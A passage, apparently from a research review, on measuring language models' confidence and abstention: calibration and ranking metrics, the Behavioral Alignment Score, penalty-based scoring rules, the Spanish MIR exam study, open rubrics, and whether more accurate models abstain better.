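Some of these measures improve when a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence becomes no more useful. If a model always states 95% confidence, ranking its answers by confidence puts them in random order. The table shows such a model's results on a long test at two levels of accuracy.

| Measure | 60% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
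| ECE | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| AURC, ties in random order | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| E-AURC, ties in random order | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on every question and its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.05 because accuracy is now closer to the stated confidence. In the Brier score, the calibration term falls from 0.35² to 0.05², and the accuracy term a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Resolution is zero in both cases because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the tied answers are ordered at random, the expected selective risk is the same at every level of coverage, so the expected AURC equals the share of wrong answers.

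E-AURC also depends on accuracy, though it was meant not to. Under random ordering it is about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate, and this shrinks as accuracy rises above 37%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports that several studies have found E-AURC to be sensitive to overall accuracy. A ratio in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* handles differences in accuracy better. It places AURC on a scale from random ordering (0) to perfect ordering (1), and the model that always states 95% gets 0 at any accuracy.

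If a new model scores 90% on an exam where the old one scored 60%, its ECE, Brier score and AURC will probably all improve too, but that isn't evidence that it has become better at recognising its errors. It is fairer to compare each model's results with what a constant confidence would achieve at the same accuracy.

AUROC is safer for this purpose, but it can mislead someone choosing between models. A model with 95% accuracy whose confidence ranks its answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AURC of 0.05, while a model with 60% accuracy and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and an AURC of 0.09. A user who cares only about the average share of wrong answers is better off with the first model, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

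### The Behavioral Alignment Score

AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the confidences, so adding a constant to all of them, or squeezing them together near 100% without reordering them, changes neither metric. *ECUAS_n* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a major flaw in AURC, because users can't easily interpret confidences that are not probabilities. Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to account for both the order and size of the confidences.

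They start with a user who wants an answer only if the probability that it is right is at least t. A right answer earns the user 1 point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), and an abstention earns nothing. The model answers when its stated confidence s is at least t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives each answer a score:

s  if the answer is right
s + ln(1 − s)  if it is wrong

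BAS is the mean of these scores. It is at most 1, and a model that always abstains gets 0. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score.

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −2.05 at 95%, and −3.62 at 99%. At 100% the logarithm would be infinite, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where an error scores −8.21. In the ten-question example, BAS is 0.22 with the errors at the bottom, 0.04 with the errors in the middle, and −0.06 with the errors at ranks 1, 5 and 9. Because the last score is negative, a user with no particular threshold would be slightly better off if that model never answered.

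Wu and colleagues found a case of disagreement on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model score almost identically on the usual measures.

| | Llama 3.3 | Mistral (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

The difference is that Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence very close to 100%. Stating 100% instead of 95% on a wrong answer adds five points to the gap that ECE measures, but it quadruples the BAS penalty. If a model raised its confidence from 95% to 100% on 28% of its answers, all of them wrong, its ECE would rise by only 1.4 points, while its BAS would fall by 1.7, about the difference in BAS between these two models.

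Such errors can't be very rare here, though Wu and colleagues describe them as rare but heavily penalized. Even if all of Llama's other errors were at 95% confidence, about a fifth of its answers would have to be wrong at higher confidence to produce its average of −2.97. The gap also depends on the confidence cap. With a cap of 99.9%, an error at full confidence would score −5.91 instead of −8.21. Users have reason to care about the difference between 95% and 100%, since someone with a threshold of 98% would see Llama's worst errors but not errors at 95%. How much that difference should count is a judgement about how many users have thresholds that high.

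BAS is lenient toward excessive caution. Wu and colleagues give an example in which two models each get one answer right and one wrong. The model that states 99.9% confidence in both answers has the same Brier score as the model that states 0.1% in both, but its BAS is −2.45, while the other model's is just above zero. The model that states 0.1% would almost never answer, so it scores about the same as one that always abstains. This may be the right priority for medical advice, but a score near zero can mean that a model is harmless but not useful.

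Wu and colleagues used another 1,000 SimpleQA questions to measure how often Llama was right at each level of stated confidence, then adjusted its stated confidence to match. ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. The recalibration removed the overconfidence, but a model that stated 19.4% confidence for every answer would also get a BAS of 0.02, so the adjusted numbers were of very little use for choosing between answers.

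Like the older measures, BAS improves with accuracy alone. The model that always states 95% gets −0.25 at 60% accuracy and 0.65 at 90%. This makes sense for a measure of how useful a model is, and it means that a higher BAS is not by itself evidence of better abstention. (How BAS varies with accuracy across models is a separate question.)

Estienne and colleagues' own measure, ECUAS, has a similar purpose. It assigns one penalty to errors and another to rejected answers, then averages the total over all possible rejection penalties. A parameter, n, controls how heavily confident errors count. For open questions with n = 1, ECUAS equals the Brier score plus the share of wrong answers. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0, the strictest setting, when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

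### A larger model with higher calibration error

In Yan and Guo's *Chinese Decision* models, calibration and ranking move in opposite directions. The models choose among listed options in a single step, without writing any text, and their confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. Yan and Guo trained models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on about 305,000 questions with one correct option, in general subjects, medicine, law and finance.

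| | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.11% | 84.11% | 85.97% |
| ECE | 0.27% | 0.64% | 1.00% |
| AURC | 3.40% | 3.08% | 2.52% |
| E-AURC | 1.89% | 1.75% | 1.48% |
| Accuracy on the most confident 80% | 92.53% | 93.24% | 94.72% |

The largest model has the worst ECE of the three but the best result in every other row. Yan and Guo conclude that it is the one to use for abstaining below a threshold, and that its higher accuracy does not explain all of its lead.

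The largest model ranks its answers slightly better than the smallest. Its E-AURC is 22% lower, but its higher accuracy would have lowered E-AURC by 15% even under random ordering. On a scale from 0 (random ordering) to 1 (perfect ordering), the three models' published figures work out to about 0.877, 0.880 and 0.886.

The rise in ECE is also less bad than it looks, because the smallest model's 0.27% comes from pooling all four subject areas. The model is overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors cancel within each confidence group. Its ECE in each area alone is between 1.1% and 4.0%. The largest model has a lower ECE than the smallest in medicine, law and finance, and a higher one on general questions (2.91% against 1.68%). A hospital or law firm that chose the smallest model for its pooled ECE would therefore get the worse-calibrated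 model for its field.

These results don't establish that larger models are worse calibrated overall. Yan and Guo trained each model only once, and they trained the smallest with a different objective from the other two. They also trained a second set of models both to choose options and to extract names and other details from text. In that set, the largest model had the lowest pooled ECE (0.14%) and E-AURC (1.35%) of all six models.

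### Confidence attached to an abstention

A tester can still ask a model how confident it is when it abstains, but that confidence can't be used to calculate ECE. ECE compares the model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer was correct, and an abstention gives no answer to grade.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, show how much trouble this causes in practice. They asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented people and things, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and documents with the requested detail removed. After each response, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and to report 0 if it had given no substantive answer.

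The models often didn't comply. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models, with a median of 35.6%. Otherwise, eleven of the models mostly gave a 1, apparently as a yes-or-no flag. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 or 0.98, plausibly to express confidence that abstaining was right.

Including the confidence a model reports when it abstains could change ECE substantially. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with an ECE of 0.20 and abstains on another 50 questions, and the tester counts the abstentions as wrong. If the model reports 0% confidence for each abstention, its ECE drops to 0.10. If it gives the same answers and abstains on the same questions but reports 97% for each abstention, its ECE could rise to about 0.59.

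Şenol and colleagues therefore computed ECE only on answers that the model gave without hedging. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient is a weighted sum of one minus this ECE (25%), the share of responses in which the model abstained or hedged (30%), and the share in which it avoided an unqualified wrong answer (45%). The quotient ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

Models that abstained more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions, more than any other model, but its ECE on the rest was 0.42. Claude 5 Sonnet did so on 74% and had the lowest ECE, at 0.14. GPT-5.4-mini did so on 28% and had the second-lowest, at 0.37. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

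A drawback of leaving out abstentions is that each model's ECE covers a different set of questions, the ones it answered. Haiku's covers only about 14% of the test. On half of the questions, no substantive answer could be right, so ECE there is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers.

The quotient is also a poor measure of whether a model abstains too much. A model that answered one question correctly with full confidence and abstained on the other 2,999 would score almost 1.

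## How the scoring rule decides whether abstaining pays

The Epistemic Honesty Quotient gives a lot of credit for abstaining, while most exams give none. The right amount of credit depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong answer costs b points and a blank earns nothing. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

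p·a − (1 − p)·b

This is above zero, so answering beats leaving a blank, when

p > b/(a + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Only the ratio of b to a matters, so +3 and −1 give the same incentive as +1 and −⅓.

| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish residency exam (MIR) | +3 | −1 | 0.25 |
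| Right minus wrong | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 9 | +1 | −9 | 0.9 |

Ravikumar credits this rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Ravikumar also notes that two scoring rules with the same break-even probability rank a set of models in the same order, whatever points they award.

A tester can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of L points is equivalent to a reward of t = L/(1 + L) for an abstention. With a penalty of 3, for example, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −3. Scoring them 1, 0.75 and 0 instead keeps the gaps between them in the same proportion, so a model should answer in the same cases. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model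 should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Models A and B from the first section show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. Both get 85 of 100 questions right when they answer everything. Model A's 20 least confident answers include all 15 of its errors, while model B's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

| Penalty for an error | Either model, answering everything | Model A, withholding 20 | Model B, withholding 20 |
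|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 80 | 68 |
| ⅓ (the MIR) | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 56 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 32 |
| 9 | −50 | 80 | −40 |

Model A's 20 worst answers are right 25% of the time. Withholding them loses five points when errors carry no penalty, makes no difference under the MIR's rule, where 25% is the break-even accuracy, and gains ten points when an error loses as many points as a right answer earns. Model B never gains from using its confidence to choose which answers to withhold. At a penalty of 9, withholding 20 answers does raise its score, but only because its 85% accuracy is below the break-even of 90%, and withholding every answer would raise it further.

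### Why guessing wins when errors are free

If wrong answers lose no points, the break-even probability is zero and a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this is true whatever the model believes. Some response must earn the point, so at least one possible answer has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. On average, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on a question with four options and 1/365 of a point on a question about somebody's birthday.

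A model that knew everything would not have to choose between guessing and abstaining, but their other theorems imply that a model will not know everything, even if its training data contain no errors. In a simplified setting, they show that a model trained only to predict the next word will make up answers at a rate no lower than roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This result covers only the first stage of training. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions, but its accuracy score will then be one point lower for each question it would have guessed correctly.

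Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. They include GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, where models fix faults in software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields. Only WildBench gives any credit for abstaining, and it gives little. It uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. An "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, the grades for an unhelpful response. A fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a wrong answer can still score higher than an honest abstention.

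Some tests offer better scoring than their headline number. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to answer as many questions correctly as possible without attempting those on which it was unsure. Kalai and colleagues note that people often report only SimpleQA accuracy. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on a cleaned-up version of the test, describes a prompt that discourages abstention by telling models they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. This is at least fair to cautious models, because the prompt makes it clear that they should guess.

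Whether the model knows this can make a large difference. OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and its successor, given in the first section, don't show whether the two models would do equally well if both had to answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, later ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, once without stating a scoring rule and once telling them to always give a best guess.

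| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini by default, but slightly higher accuracy when it is told that errors carry no penalty. That instruction led it to answer an additional 62% or so of the test's questions, which added only 5.8 points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. So it had abstained mostly on questions it could not answer, and accuracy counted those abstentions against it.

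Even without any instruction, GPT-5-mini would have overtaken the other model on their original responses if the scoring rule had deducted more than about a twelfth of a point per error.

### The Spanish residency exam

Doctors in Spain compete for specialty training posts in an exam called the MIR (*Médico Interno Residente*), which takes away a point for a wrong answer and gives three for a right one. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used it to test whether language models could gain from abstaining on a real exam. They took 1,552 four-option questions from the eight exams of 2018 to 2025 and gave them to four open models small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B. (The numbers are sizes in billions of parameters.)

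The models named an option without reasoning first, and their confidence was that option's token probability divided by the total for all four options. They were not told about the penalty. The researchers decided afterwards which answers to withhold, so the study shows whether abstaining would have improved the models' scores, but not whether the models would have abstained themselves.

All four models were overconfident. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.99, their accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.76, and their ECE was between 0.21 and 0.29. But they were fairly good at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B.

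This raw confidence can never be below 25%, so comparing it directly with the break-even would never lead to an answer being withheld. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues therefore converted confidence into an estimated chance of being right. For each exam, they sorted the model's answers on the other seven exams by confidence into ten equal-sized groups and measured the percentage right in each group. They then withheld any answer on that exam whose confidence fell in a group where less than 25% of the answers were right.

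There were no such groups, so the procedure answered every question for all four models on all eight exams, and the gain from abstaining was zero in all 32 cases. Even the least confident tenth of a model's answers on the other exams was right between 29% and 47% of the time. Leaving out the least confident tenth within each exam after seeing the results would have lowered the score in 28 of the 32 cases and raised it by at most 3.7 points in the other four.

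The models did well without abstaining. Gemma-3-27B's result on the 2023 exam would have put it at about 1,628th in the national ranking, with 43 of 45 specialties still available. This rank is a rough estimate, with a margin of error from about 561st to 3,687th, and it assumes a typical academic record, which counts for 10% of the total. Training on leaked questions does not seem to explain the scores, because all four models were at least as accurate on the exam held after their release as on the older ones.

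The scoring rule helps explain the lack of any gain from abstaining. On a question with four options, scoring +3 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one gives a blind guess an expected score of zero. Someone who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and should guess. A model that spreads its belief over four options always gives at least one of them 25% or more, so if those beliefs are calibrated, its best option never falls below the break-even probability of 25%. Abstaining can only help where the model does worse than chance, for example on questions where it reliably picks a plausible wrong option. The same holds for any exam with k options that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, since the break-even probability is then 1/k.

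The zero therefore reflects the scoring rule more than the four models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that the MIR cannot show whether a model's confidence predicts its errors. Gemma-3-27B would still have answered every question and got the same score if its confidence had been random.

### The same exam with a larger penalty

The accuracy figures from Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues are enough to work out how a larger penalty would change the scores, though they did not rescore the exam with one. Out of 100 questions, the ten that Gemma-3-27B is least confident about yield about 3.9 right answers and 6.1 wrong ones. At +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering those ten loses 2.3 points, so skipping them would raise the score by that amount. The last two columns of the table give this calculation for each model, first under the MIR's rule (+1 for a right answer,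 −1/3 for a wrong one) and then at +1 and −1.

| | Accuracy | Least confident tenth, share right | Change from skipping it, MIR rule | Change from skipping it, +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 38.7% | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 36.8% | −1.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 44.5% | −2.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 30.3% | −0.7 | +3.9 |

Scoring +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one would distinguish useful confidence from noise. Skipping a random tenth of its answers would lower Gemma-3-27B's score by about 5.2 points, whereas skipping its least confident tenth raises the score by 2.3. However, the size of the gain is a poor measure of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gains the most because it makes the most errors and so has the most to remove, but it has the lowest AUROC of the four models.

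A hospital could use such a rule even with overconfident models, provided it knew where to put the threshold. The researchers report that at confidences below 0.9, accuracy was under 50% in nearly every group with at least ten answers. A break-even of 0.5 would therefore correspond to a threshold of roughly 0.9 on these models' confidence scale. The penalties that clinical errors might deserve would require a higher threshold, and most of the models' answers have confidences so close to 1 that small differences would determine which ones to withhold.

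Even a small penalty can separate abstaining from guessing if the questions are hard enough. SimpleQA has no options to choose from, so the chance of a correct guess can be below 25%. Under the MIR's scoring rule, GPT-5-mini's original responses would earn 9.1 points per 100 questions, and its responses when told to guess would earn −3.8. Abstaining pays when a model has a recognisable group of answers whose chance of being correct is below the break-even, which depends on the questions as well as the penalty.

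No penalty for wrong answers would catch the right answers with unsound reasons that the study also found. The models were about as confident in those as in right answers with sound reasons, so a threshold would not remove them. (The share with unsound reasons may be too high. No physician checked the language model that judged the reasons, and it sometimes misread a reason for rejecting a negatively worded option.)

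### What medical fine-tuning changed

MedGemma-27B is Gemma-3-27B with additional medical training, so comparing the two shows what that training did. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that MedGemma was 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the original over the eight exams. Its average confidence fell by 4.7 points, about twice the drop in accuracy, which made it less overconfident and lowered its ECE by 0.026.

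MedGemma's AUROC rose by only 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.028. The training seems to have lowered the model's confidence generally without making it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital that sets its own threshold gains little from this, since it could get a similar effect by raising the threshold for the original model. The loss of accuracy lowered MedGemma's score by about three points per 100 questions under the MIR's rule. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, it would still be about four points behind the original model after each skipped its least confident tenth of questions.

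The results were slightly better on the 194 questions of the most recent exam, where the two models were about equally accurate and MedGemma's ECE was 0.059 lower. MedGemma's ranking was still no better. These results come from one pair of models, one Spanish prompt and answers without reasoning, so another medical model could give different results.

### Telling the model the rule

The models in the MIR study were not told about the penalties. Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 preprint that accuracy scores encourage guessing, and in the version that *Nature* published in 2026 they propose telling the model how the test will be scored, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that right answers receive 1 and wrong answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the model would be told to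 give its best guess. A model can then guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do, and its scores on the two tests show whether it can adjust to the scoring rule.

In February 2026, they tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models. They wanted to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check from the first section, in which a model answers twice and the system abstains if the answers disagree. Each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

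| | No rule stated, errors free | No rule stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors free | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

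The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboards would leave it out. When the scoring rule is stated, the check raises every score. Kalai and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer open rubrics, but two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. First, the check also helps all four models when errors lose a point and the models aren't told, so a hidden penalty would be enough to encourage its use. Second, when the stated rule did not penalize errors, the researchers used a different check that chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, so it unsurprisingly improved accuracy.

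The better argument for stating the rule is that, at a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher when they were told it, with or without the check. Stating the rule makes even a comparison by accuracy fairer. With no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and trailed GPT-5 by 12 points. When both were told that errors carried no penalty, the gap was four points.

Kalai and colleagues also stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without the consistency check, all four models had negative scores at both, so a program that abstained on every question would have scored higher. If a model gets c questions right and w wrong at a penalty of L, its total score, c − L·w, is negative exactly when the share of its answers that are right, c/(c + w), is below the break-even. Each model was therefore right on less than 75% of the questions it chose to answer at a penalty of 3, and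 on less than 90% at a penalty of 9.

The researchers call this strong overconfidence. The models may instead have estimated their chances reasonably but failed to apply the stated threshold. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but in both cases the models gave answers they should have withheld under the rule.

### Scoring abstentions separately

Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards count right answers, errors and abstentions separately, and rank models by a score that includes a penalty. He also proposes reporting the abstention rate, measures of calibration, and results on groups of questions where abstaining is the right response. These groups are easiest to build from questions that something outside the model makes unanswerable, such as a question about the current time in a town when the model has no clock. It is harder to predict which facts a given model will lack.

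He rescored the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024 to show how a penalty would change their scores. The table shows five of the models, with scores per 100 questions.

| | Not attempted | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 42.7 | 48.1 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 38.2 | 60.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 28.9 | 36.1 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
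| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0 | 5.7 | 19.3 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3 | 5.1 | 19.6 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Abstaining on everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy, but at a penalty of 1 it ranks sixth of the eight models, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, even though 77% of the answers it gave were wrong. When every model is below the break-even, they all lose points on average by answering, so the ranking mostly shows which one answered least.

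Ravikumar would deal with this by publishing the scores over a range of penalties, so readers could see how large the penalty for an error must be before a model stops being worth consulting. Each model beats a blank paper until the penalty is high enough that the break-even equals the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted. That happens at a break-even of 47% for o1-preview and about 23% for Claude 3 Sonnet. A user who needs 90% of answers to be right could use neither model on questions like these.

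Such a range of scores comes from marking the same responses in different ways, so it does not show what the models would have done had they known the penalty. An open rubric does show this, because it tells the models the penalty, but testing many thresholds means rerunning the whole test for each one.

Some developers and testers already score abstentions. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses scores of +1 and −1. Ravikumar writes that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, does the same in its AA-Omniscience test, and that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero.

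### Problems with penalties

No single penalty suits every use. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, getting an acronym's expansion wrong does less harm than getting a lift's capacity limit wrong. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the lift's capacity is worse than understating it. In a clinic, if acting on a wrong recommendation does 19 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested models with a stated penalty as high as 100 points, which puts the break-even probability at 99%. Publishing a range of penalties lets each user pick one, but users still have to estimate how much harm errors would do in their own work, and few have done so.

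Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A developer could therefore train a model to do well on open rubrics without changing how it behaves in ordinary conversations. A tester who only measures how often a model abstains could also conclude that it is responding to the stakes when it is responding to the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that telling small open models they could reply "I abstain" had a far larger effect than changing the stated threshold.

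Calibration scores can be gamed in a similar way. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration error by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. Ravikumar suggests instead using a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, computed over the answers a model gives. He accepts that this score, like an ECE that leaves out abstentions, is strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage.

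Large penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a model knows every answer, but 3% of the questions have the wrong key. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would score 97 − 27 = 70 out of 100. If 10% had the wrong key, it would score zero, the same as if it had left every question blank. The error rates that Gema and colleagues found in parts of MMLU are high enough for this to matter. A test that uses large penalties to reward caution therefore needs a more accurate answer key than one that only counts right answers, and Ravikumar regards clean keys as a precondition for his proposal.

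Ravikumar also worries that an overall score would hide differences in how often a model abstains for different groups of users. For example, a model that knows less medicine in Swahili than in English should abstain more often in Swahili, so Swahili speakers would get fewer answers. He recommends reporting each group's abstention rate alongside its accuracy on attempted questions, using equally difficult questions for each group. If the model abstains more for one group than its accuracy there justifies, that group loses answers that would have been right.

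His proposal covers only questions with a definite answer. In a long response, a model's confidence can be high for one sentence and low for the next, and researchers have not agreed on how to classify such a response as an answer or an abstention.

It is also unclear how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that popular benchmarks reward guessing and argue that developers optimise for these scores throughout development, but they did not test how much this changes models' behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores lower than o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA accuracy, so developers evidently can accept a lower score in return for fewer errors. Ravikumar grants that post-training has made deployed models better at abstaining without any leaderboard reform. He conjectures that it helps mainly where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and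 not where it is confident in a wrong answer. He says he would no longer consider the reform necessary if post-training alone got the error rate below 10% on a benchmark of questions that are unanswerable for external reasons.

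## Whether models with higher accuracy abstain better

Developers can train a model to guess less without teaching it anything new. Models that know more might still tend to abstain better, which would make a high exam score some evidence of good abstention. Most studies that compare several models find that the more accurate ones have more useful confidence. Part of this pattern follows arithmetically from their higher accuracy, however, and exam scores help little in choosing among the highest-scoring models, which are the ones a hospital would consider.

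### Medical exam questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports the accuracy and ECE of six models on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. The results are averaged over 20 specialties, with 100 questions from each. The last column of the table shows each model's error rate, which is also the ECE it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

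| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

The more accurate models were slightly better calibrated. The rank correlation between high accuracy and low ECE is 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in five.

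Even this weak relationship disappears when each model's ECE is compared with the ECE it would have got by always claiming certainty. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, but its ECE was almost equal to this baseline. GPT-5-nano had the lowest accuracy, but its ECE was 40% below its baseline, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger reduction, at 47%. Ranking the models by this reduction gives a correlation with accuracy of −0.14.

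The researchers suggest that larger models assess themselves better, because GPT-5 had a lower ECE than its two smaller versions. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, and ECE rose by 2.8 points. ECE would rise by about that much if GPT-5-mini were as confident as GPT-5 but wrong more often. From GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano, accuracy fell by another four points but ECE hardly changed, so GPT-5-nano probably stated lower confidence.

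Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. Mean ECE ranged from 0.041 on skin diseases, where the models were also most accurate, to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where they were least accurate. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the more accurate models were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* measured this too. In mid-2024, its researchers gave nine models 2,522 USMLE questions from MedQA. They recorded each model's stated confidence and the token probability of the option it chose. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that were right when the token probability was above a threshold, which the researchers set for each model where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. (Accuracies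 marked "about" follow from the study's other figures.)

| | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above the token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 79% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% |
| Phi-3-Medium | about 67% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | about 64% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% |
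| Llama 3.1 8B | about 62% | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 60% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 57% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% |

The better scorers discriminated better by both measures, and the order by token probability is almost the same as the order by accuracy. AUROC does not rise automatically with accuracy, so this is fairly good evidence that models which know more medicine also have a better signal of their own errors. The difference would matter in practice. Withholding the 28% or so of GPT-4o's answers below its threshold would cut the share of wrong answers from 11% to about 2%. GPT-3.5 would have to withhold about 46% of its answers, and 27% of the rest would still be wrong. (Both results are slightly flattering, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same questions.)

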